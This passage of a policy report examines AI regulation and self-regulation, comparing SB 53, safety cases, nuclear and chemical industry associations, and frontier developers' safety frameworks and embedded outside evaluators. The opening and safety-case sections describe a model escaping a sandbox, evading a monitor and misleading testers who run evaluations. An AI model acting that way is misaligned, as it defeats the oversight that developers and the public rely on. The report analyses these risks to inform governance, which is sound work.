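Aircraft engineers can multiply the failure rates of two safeguards to estimate how often both will fail, provided the failures are independent. Aircraft sensors can fail together too, but they don't try to avoid detection, as an AI model might. Suppose a sandbox fails to stop 1 in 1,000 escape attempts, and a monitor misses 1 in 100. If the two failures are independent, 1 attempt in 100,000 will lead to an unnoticed escape. But a model capable enough to get out of the sandbox may also be better at evading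 the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the successful escapes, 1 attempt in 2,000 will lead to an unnoticed escape, 50 times as many.

### Safety cases and capability thresholds

One reply is that regulators could require a safety case instead of a precise estimate of every risk. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators already require safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The company has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for mistakes in it.

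A safety case also specifies how the model will be used. A developer might show that a model is safe for writing software on a closed network, where every action passes through a monitor, without claiming that it is safe to run unsupervised on the internet. The regulator could then approve the model only for that use, much as the FDA can approve a drug for a narrower group of patients than its maker wanted.

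In a safety case, a developer might argue that its model lacks the ability to cause a disaster, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. Lack of ability is easiest to show, but this argument gets weaker as models improve. The evidence on monitoring makes it harder to rely on safeguards. To show that a model wouldn't try to cause harm, a developer has to predict its behaviour in situations that testers never created, and a model that recognises a test could mislead the testers. Safety cases therefore leave the measurement problem unsolved, but they make a developer show which uncertain claims its product depends on.

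Capability thresholds avoid part of the problem because they are based on what a model can do rather than how likely it is to do it. For example, a rule could require a developer to prove that certain safeguards work before releasing a model that can break into a well-defended company network without help. Testers can test for this ability many times without knowing how many criminals will later use the model.

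The threshold has to leave a margin for progress between tests. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months and its developer tests every six, the model could handle tasks almost three times as long by the next test. Testers may also miss an ability that users later bring out with better tools or instructions. Under SB 53, the developer chooses both the threshold and the response, so it can change a threshold it finds inconvenient.

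### Could early rules fix the wrong standard?

Many supporters of SB 53 like it because it requires little. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) argues that transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues for incident reports over approval before release, so that lawmakers can respond to demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones.

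The law's definition of a frontier model is an example of a rule that becomes outdated. Suppose developers become five times as efficient at training models each year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take 2 × 10²⁵ a year later and 4 × 10²⁴ after two years. That is below both California's threshold and the EU's lower one, though the model would be just as capable.

SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations seems to miss some frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year took less computation than this to train, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 had warned that a fixed threshold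 could miss smaller models with dangerous abilities while catching larger, ordinary ones.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definition, but lawmakers would have to make any change. The European Commission can move faster because it can classify a model below the computing threshold as a systemic risk. Another Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) suggests regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI instead of individual models, as American regulators often do with banks and insurers. A company's obligations would then continue even if its next model used less computing power. This approach could still miss a small company with an unusually capable model.

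The risk of a bad rule is a reason to let regulators update numbers and tests, but only a weak reason to avoid reporting rules or safety duties. For example, an obligation to tell a victim about a cyberattack doesn't depend on how the AI model works. The case for starting with transparency also depends on governments learning enough to write better rules later, but SB 53 didn't cover the incidents in its first year from which they could have learned the most.

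Requiring approval before release is harder to justify. Delay could keep a useful medical or security tool from people who need it, the same problem that Peltzman found in drug regulation. A regulator that relied on poor tests might also approve dangerous models while holding up safe ones. The case for approval is strongest for abilities that could cause a disaster so large that there would be no chance to learn from it.

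### Who could block a model in the United States

California's SB 53 wouldn't let the state stop a dangerous release even if the developer had reported the danger. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a national law should give federal experts emergency powers for such a case.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

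Anthropic's draft would reverse the burden of proof that drug companies face. A developer could release a model that nobody understood unless officials proved that a catastrophe was imminent. Suppose government experts thought a model had a 2% chance of helping someone cause a pandemic within a year. Most people would find that risk unacceptable, but a judge might reasonably decide that it isn't imminent.

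A good reason to involve the courts is that officials who could block any model on their own authority might use that power against a company they disliked. The federal government has already punished Anthropic for refusing to allow some military uses of its models. But judges could review an order soon after officials issue it, much as the FAA can ground an aircraft immediately when it finds an emergency and the company can challenge the decision afterwards. A short emergency order with quick court review would protect developers without making the public wait for a lawsuit to end.

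Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company said the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The wording matters because the federal government has opposed state rules for frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes, and Congress could remove state protections without replacing them.

In testimony to Congress, Thierer argued that California and New York should not be setting AI policy for the whole country. Developers have a reasonable complaint if they must send slightly different reports to dozens of states. But SB 53 already lets California address this by allowing developers to follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, provided that the federal rule is at least as strict.

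## Industry self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals

Firms usually know more than a regulator about how their own technology can fail, whether it is a reactor or an AI model. This is the main argument for self-regulation, in which the firms in an industry set safety rules and enforce them on themselves, usually through an association. However, each firm has an incentive to benefit from the industry's good reputation while leaving the others to earn it. American nuclear operators seem to have largely overcome this problem after 1979, but American chemical companies, which began trying in 1989, had much less success.

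### Why rivals would police one another

An accident at one firm can hurt its competitors, because customers, investors and lawmakers often can't tell which firms are careful. When some American spinach turned out to be contaminated, sales of all salad products fell. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) gives this example and cites research by Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman, who found that a drug recall by one company lowered the share prices of 50 rivals by 1%.

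Suppose an industry has 20 firms, and an accident at any firm costs that firm $30 million and each of the others $10 million. A $5 million precaution would cut a firm's chance of an accident by 10 percentage points, saving that firm only $3 million on average, so no firm takes it alone. Suppose an association then inspects all 20 firms, at a cost of $2 million per firm, and makes every firm take the precaution. Each firm pays $7 million and saves an average of $22 million, $19 million of it from preventing accidents at other firms. But each firm would still gain $2 million by secretly skipping the precaution, so the association has to be able to catch and punish firms that do.

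Barnett and King looked for this kind of shared loss in the American chemical industry. In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Five years later the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt. Barnett and King measured how the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations moved in the five days after each of 92 smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000.

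Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1%, or $110 million for a firm worth $10 billion. After Responsible Care began, the loss was negligible.

The programme seems to have worked by limiting the losses caused by its members' own accidents. Members were no better protected than non-members from the effects of accidents at other firms. Barnett and King think the likely reason is communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours and planned for emergencies with local officials, while the association spent millions on advertising. Barnett and King did not measure this outreach directly. They did test whether the losses had faded with time as people forgot Bhopal, and found no significant sign of this.

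This finding casts doubt on the idea that a shared reputation will make an industry safer. An association can protect its members' reputation by making their plants safer or by reassuring people about plants that are no safer than before. If reassurance is cheaper and works, companies have much less reason to police one another.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators made the problem worse, and part of the reactor's core melted. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* (2012) reports that the accident had no adverse health effects but exposed serious weaknesses in how companies ran their plants. Valves had failed in the same way eleven times before, and nobody had passed the lesson on to the rest of the industry. Many executives had treated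 a nuclear plant much like a coal plant and concentrated on its output.

The Three Mile Island accident harmed the whole nuclear industry. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) reports that companies cancelled about 100 planned plants and that no new plant received a licence for 32 years. Walter McCarthy, who ran the utility Detroit Edison, told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". The utilities founded INPO in December 1979 to inspect one another's plants.

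*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) describes how the institute reviews plants. A team that includes engineers from other companies visits a plant, examines its equipment and procedures, and judges how well its staff and managers do their jobs. The institute then presents the results to the company's chief executive in front of the plant's managers. By 2010 it had carried out more than 1,200 of these reviews, an average of over 16 per plant.

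The institute also grades each plant from one to five. Once a year the chief executives meet in private, and the institute's president shows them everyone's grades by name, a practice one chief executive called "management by embarrassment". Executives with the best plants get a plaque, while those with the worst have to discuss their problems in front of their peers.

At first the institute sent its reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame the worst performers. But executives worried about what might happen if the reports were too frank, and the inspectors toned the reports down. The institute now sends each report only to the plant's owner, and its head has said that this made discussions more candid, but the public can't check whether the institute is doing its job.

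Embarrassment was not always enough. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, inspectors found that managers were not enforcing proper standards, and a year later they found serious problems again. The institute's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, and then met the company's executives, but the problems continued. Finally the institute formed a panel from across the industry, which harshly criticised the company's leaders, and the board pushed them into early retirement. The board was also under pressure from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had already closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty.

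The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations can't close a plant, but it can alert the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has the power to do so. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the institute had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the commission, and that in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. A poor grade from the institute also costs a utility money, because insurers use the grades to set premiums and investors use them to judge utilities' shares.

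### How much did the institute improve safety?

American nuclear plants improved greatly after the institute began its work. Wallace, a former nuclear executive, gives these figures for a typical plant:

| | 1980s | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per year | 7 | 0 |
| Radiation exposure | Within legal limits | One sixth of the 1980s level |

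High output is only indirect evidence of safety, because a plant can run for more of the year either by having fewer faults or by continuing to run when it should stop. The fall in automatic shutdowns is better evidence, because a reactor's protective systems trigger them when something goes wrong. Taylor and Wolak also cite other research which found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after Three Mile Island than before, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest.

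It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the institute. Every operator joined, so researchers have no similar group of American plants outside it for comparison. Output had also been rising since the early 1970s, when plants produced less than half of what they could have. Many other things changed after 1979:

- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own oversight, and a research body that the utilities funded developed common safety guidelines.
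- Companies merged or sold their plants to more experienced operators. In 1991, 101 utilities owned a share of a nuclear plant, but by 2012 ten companies owned more than 70% of the industry's capacity.
- Some states let owners earn more if their plants ran more of the time, and others let them sell electricity at market prices.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations probably deserves some of the credit for safety improvements at US nuclear plants. It made companies share the kind of lesson that could have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, and it forced changes at Peach Bottom that managers had resisted. But nobody has been able to separate its contribution from those of other causes.

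### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a similar motive. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's Responsible Care programme asked members to adopt more than 100 practices in areas such as pollution, accident prevention and relations with neighbours.

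The programme required companies to carry out certain activities but not to achieve particular results. Members had to work on reducing their waste, for example, but could choose their own targets. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently broke the rules, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox wrote.

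Some members did not keep even simple promises. In 1992 a campaign group called 192 facilities and asked nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and that 17% of those, or about 19 facilities, answered every question.

King and Lenox studied toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. The companies that joined Responsible Care started out dirtier than average and improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for lasting differences between firms, so the programme may not have slowed its members' progress, but King and Lenox found no evidence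 that it sped it up. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully report large improvements even if the programme had achieved nothing.

A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, had better data on plant size and did more to account for which firms chose to join. It followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no reduction in air pollution per employee. The plausible range for the programme's effect ran from a 2% cut to a 12% increase. In some versions of the analysis, members' pollution rose by 7% to 9% relative to similar non-members, about as much as the industry normally cut in a year.

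### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They looked at 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents, at 1.59 a year for every 100 plants compared with 1.12 at other plants, but companies with more dangerous plants may have been keener to join.

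To deal with this, the researchers used an instrument, a variable that affected whether a firm joined but had no effect of its own on accidents. They chose the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consisted of "hazardous air pollutants", which federal rules were already forcing firms to cut. A firm with a high share would already have to do much of what Responsible Care required, so it could join at little extra cost. The equipment that removes pollutants from waste gas doesn't stop a worker falling or a tank exploding, so the share should not affect accidents directly.

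Using this method, they estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year per 100 members' plants, a reduction of 69%. The result was only weakly significant, and they found no significant effect on fatal accidents. The 69% estimate also implies that members' plants would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 without the programme, almost four times the rate at other plants, which is a very large difference to attribute to which firms chose to join. When they instead compared members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar measured characteristics, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme may well have prevented some accidents, but 69% is probably too high.

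In 2005 the association began to require members to have an outside auditor certify that they were following the programme, as many critics had asked. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used difference-in-differences to compare members with non-members across 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010, and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants.

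Serious accidents are so rare that a useful effect could have gone unnoticed. In the 2014 draft by Li and colleagues, which used a different sample, members had only 23 accidents in the first six years of certification. If certification had prevented a quarter of their accidents, they would otherwise have had about 31, and a difference of eight could easily be due to chance. The draft also found no significant benefit from membership itself between 1995 and 2010. Any early benefit may have faded, or other companies may have caught up.

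### The association's own figures

The American Chemistry Council says that Responsible Care works very well. *ACC Members Are Safer and Cleaner Than Ever Before* (Montes de Oca, 2024) reports that companies in the programme were four times safer than American manufacturing as a whole and three times safer than the chemical industry overall, and that their serious process accidents, such as large leaks and fires, had fallen by 19% in five years.

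These numbers may be accurate, but they don't show that the programme caused the difference. Manufacturing includes sawmills and foundries, where the work is dangerous for other reasons. Members also tend to be larger companies, which may have had lower injury rates before they joined. Independent researchers have tried to allow for such differences but have had trouble getting the data. Li and colleagues say the association refused repeated requests for its membership records, so they had to guess which companies were members in some years.

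The companies report the figures themselves, and the association has an interest in the result because it presents the programme as a way to avoid unnecessary regulation. In its brochure *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry*, the American Chemistry Council cites outside audits as a reason to believe its claims. Audits can confirm that a company follows the required procedures, but the research on certification found no clear evidence that they reduced accidents or pollution.

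### Does it matter who suffers the harm?

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a reason why Responsible Care might have reduced accidents but not pollution. An accident injures a company's own workers, can raise its insurance costs and causes an average of about $26 million in property damage. Toxic emissions mostly harm other people, and regulators did not restrict some of the chemicals involved, so cutting emissions brought the company little benefit. On this view, self-regulation works only for harms that the firm itself suffers.

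Firms may need a programme to make them do what is already profitable, because managers overlook things. A chief executive who has to sign a safety report and face questions from other executives will probably give safety more attention. Random inspections in California also seem to have prompted employers to take precautions that saved them money.

However, the evidence for this explanation is thin because it depends heavily on the uncertain estimate for accidents. A difference in cost could also explain the results, even if it made no difference who suffered. Cutting pollution tends to require expensive new equipment, while closer attention from managers can prevent many accidents cheaply.

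If firms already have good reason to prevent accidents, certification by outside auditors should reduce pollution more than accidents, because firms have less reason to cut pollution on their own. An early version of the emissions study seemed to confirm this, and Li and colleagues relied on it in their 2014 draft. But the version published in 2019 found no clear effect on emissions either.

The nuclear industry doesn't fit the simple version of the explanation. A bad reactor accident could do enormous harm to people outside the plant, yet the operators policed one another strictly because the public's reaction to an accident would badly hurt them all. Harm to outsiders can therefore motivate an industry if it is visible enough for the public or the government to penalize the industry. A reactor meltdown is visible enough, unlike most small increases in a legal pollutant.

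### Conditions for effective self-regulation

The two industries differed in several ways that could explain why the nuclear operators' institute had more influence over its members.

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Members | All operators, 45 companies in 1995 and 25 by 2012 | About 160 of some 1,500 firms in 1996 |
| What a rival's disaster could cost | The future of the whole industry | A worse reputation and stricter rules |
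| Who checks safety | The institute's staff and engineers from other companies | The company itself, with outside auditors from 2005 |
| What happens to poor performers | Embarrassment, higher premiums and pressure on the board | Little beyond pressure from other members |
| Government's role | A regulator that can close a plant and that the institute can alert | No comparable role in the programme |

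Sanctions are probably essential to effective self-regulation. After Chernobyl in 1986, nuclear operators around the world set up an association modelled on the American institute. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences says that the association lacks real authority and effective financial incentives, so it mainly shares information. Its members face the same shared danger as the American operators, which suggests that a common interest in safety doesn't produce strict enforcement by itself. Competition law can make sanctions difficult because it often limits how far rivals can punish one another.

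A small membership makes informal pressure easier to apply. Twenty-five chief executives can know one another's records and notice who is falling behind. The chemical association had more members to watch, and most companies in the industry were outside its reach.

Shared fate depends partly on whether the public can do without the industry. Taylor and Wolak contrast nuclear power with banking. Utilities can generate electricity in other ways, so a government can close every nuclear plant after an accident, and some European countries decided to give up nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. Governments can't close all their banks, so bankers have less reason to worry that a reckless rival will put them out of business.

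Inspectors have to be independent of the company they inspect, but they don't seem to need complete independence from the industry. The founders of the nuclear institute considered a board of outsiders, but operators would not have accepted its authority, so the board consists of industry executives. The disappointing results of certification in chemicals suggest that independent inspectors achieve little when companies face few consequences for doing badly.

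A credible regulator gives an association a threat its members can't ignore. When the US government considered a similar institute for offshore drilling after the 2010 BP oil spill, the co-chairman of its commission said any such body should supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported. But a regulator can come to depend too much on an industry's own inspectors. Some observers think the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has left much of its oversight to the institute.

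Two main cases are too few to show how much each of these conditions matters, because nuclear power had all of them and chemicals lacked most. Nuclear operators also had little to gain from skimping on safety. For many years regulators set the price of their electricity, and most operators served different regions, so a company that skimped could not take its rivals' customers. In the two-firm race at the start of this account, this would be like having a smaller prize for finishing first.

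That advantage has weakened as more plants sell electricity at market prices. In the summer of 2011, the price in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour, while a nuclear plant cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to run. At that price, closing a 1,000-megawatt reactor for ten hours to check a possible fault would cost its owner about $30 million. Taylor and Wolak warn that an owner could be tempted by such prices to keep an ageing plant running when it ought to shut down.

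## Self-regulation among frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers have published safety rules for themselves since 2023. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside each company and check how it manages risk. But the AI industry has no equivalent of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

### Safety frameworks and how they changed

In a safety framework, a developer lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous, sets a threshold for each, and promises safeguards for any model that crosses it. One threshold might be the ability to give serious help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. If a model crossed that threshold, its developer would have to block dangerous requests and guard the model more closely against theft. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and by March 2025 twelve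 companies had one.

Safety frameworks have sometimes led developers to take precautions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping to make weapons of mass destruction, so it applied the stricter safeguards tied to that threshold. But developers run most of the tests and judge the results themselves, and they can rewrite their frameworks when a commitment becomes hard to keep.

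A promise to stop even if rivals don't puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage, because a careful firm will usually lose to a fast one. Early versions of Anthropic's framework promised a pause if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who says the framework's third version, from 2026, dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Calvin also objects that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that contains no binding commitments about models it uses internally.

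Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI had already loosened its framework in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

Some changes went the other way. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports on its models, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of these reports. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that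 the trust had not requested one for the August report. Outsiders later reviewed parts of it anyway.

Amodei's broader defence is that Anthropic starts a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that safer practices are possible and its rivals copy them. Other developers published frameworks after Anthropic did, but they have also loosened them in similar ways, so companies can also copy one another when they weaken their frameworks.

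### Promises to governments and to one another

In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on public evidence that they had kept these promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

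A score of zero doesn't prove that a company had poor security, because the company may have kept its precautions secret. Whether the precautions were missing or just secret matters a lot for safety. It matters less for trust between rivals, because a company that can't tell whether its competitors are keeping a promise has less reason to keep its own.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks. They promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Several companies missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing their safety frameworks, and the agreement contained no penalty for this.

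Two more agreements followed the incidents of summer 2026. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

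Google and Meta have not signed the Paris Call, which weakens it more than its vague wording does. A signatory that holds back a dangerous model could lose customers to either company. The wording can be tightened later, but it would still apply only to companies that have joined.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. The forum publishes guidance on testing, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Sharing this information could prevent repeated mistakes, as it did when the nuclear institute spread the lessons of faulty valves. But the forum does not send inspectors to its members or grade their safety.

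### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to mostly see finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models, and a tester who sees only the model can't check that monitoring.

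In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began a pilot that led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same access.

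Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff had received this access. They have company laptops and desks, and Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. The company compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. In November OpenAI reached narrower agreements with METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and one other organisation. The table compares Transluce's terms, from *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, with METR's at Anthropic.

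| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | A few models and selected records for six weeks, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |
| Payment | None for its November assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
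| Redaction | Anthropic can remove narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model design | OpenAI can request the removal of any non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce publishes, but can't report results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Both evaluators can tell the public when redactions matter. Transluce will also send its complete findings, including any redacted material, to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's managers.

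Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. However, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

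The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies how models work internally, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. He praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

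Anthropic also works with evaluators that have less access than METR, including the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture could supply far more staff than a small nonprofit, but it makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has more to lose from offending a leading developer. Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standards for what evaluators should see.

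Even METR's independence is open to question. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its authority. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that financial auditors with such ties would have to withdraw. METR's later reports show that it is willing to criticise Anthropic, but they don't address the objection that Anthropic can revoke its authority, a power that banks don't have over their examiners.

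### What METR found at Anthropic

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. The three METR researchers worked only from the company's internal report, as METR did not yet have employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

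METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

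An argument that relies on models' limited ability stops holding as the models improve, and Anthropic's are improving quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed more than eleven weeks of work at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

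Inside access also let METR compare Anthropic's public report with the private version. In August the company stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but most readers would have assumed the factor was further below 2.

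METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A developer that judges for itself whether it has crossed a threshold has a reason to decide close cases in its own favour.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR wrote in May that the evidence in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the report's conclusion, although other evidence did. It expected Anthropic to correct the public version. In a separate three-week exercise, a METR employee attacked some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

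The main limit on these checks is that the public sees only part of the evidence. For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The terms may have been this broad because the work began in August, before Anthropic announced narrower ones. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's central conclusion.

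Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Rivals would need this kind of figure to trust one another. In the two-firm race with a failure cost of 100, two careful firms expect 49 each. A firm that secretly speeds up expects 64 if its rival never notices, and 40 if the rival notices early and speeds up too. A firm therefore does better by staying careful only if the chance of early detection is above 62.5%. An evaluator can't assure rivals of that if the company can cancel the relevant check.

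### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power to support five recommendations for associations such as the Frontier Model Forum and two for national regulators. It argues that voluntary schemes can apply companies' expertise to new risks without burdening the companies excessively. But it draws only on industries in which such schemes had been key to improving safety. A study that also included the chemical industry might have been less encouraging.

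AI developers have adopted some of the practices that helped in those two industries, but none of them fully.

| Practice | Aviation or nuclear power | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from near misses | Pilots report in confidence and rarely face a penalty for honest mistakes | Developers publish some cases, without comparable protection |
| Independent investigation | A government agency investigates every airliner crash | Evaluators look into incidents mostly with the developer's permission |
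| Inspection | Engineers from the institute and other companies visit every plant | Outsiders work inside two developers, on terms each developer negotiated |
| Comparison with rivals | Chief executives see everyone's grades | A campaign group publishes grades, mostly from public evidence |
| Sharing lessons | The institute spreads them to all operators | Members of the Frontier Model Forum share some information |

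Inspection has improved the most since Simpson and colleagues wrote. Sharing inspectors would be harder in AI than in nuclear power, because an engineer inspecting a rival could learn how it trains its models. Using METR at both Anthropic and OpenAI partly solves this, since METR doesn't sell a competing model and can apply the same standards to both.

### Would the nuclear model work?

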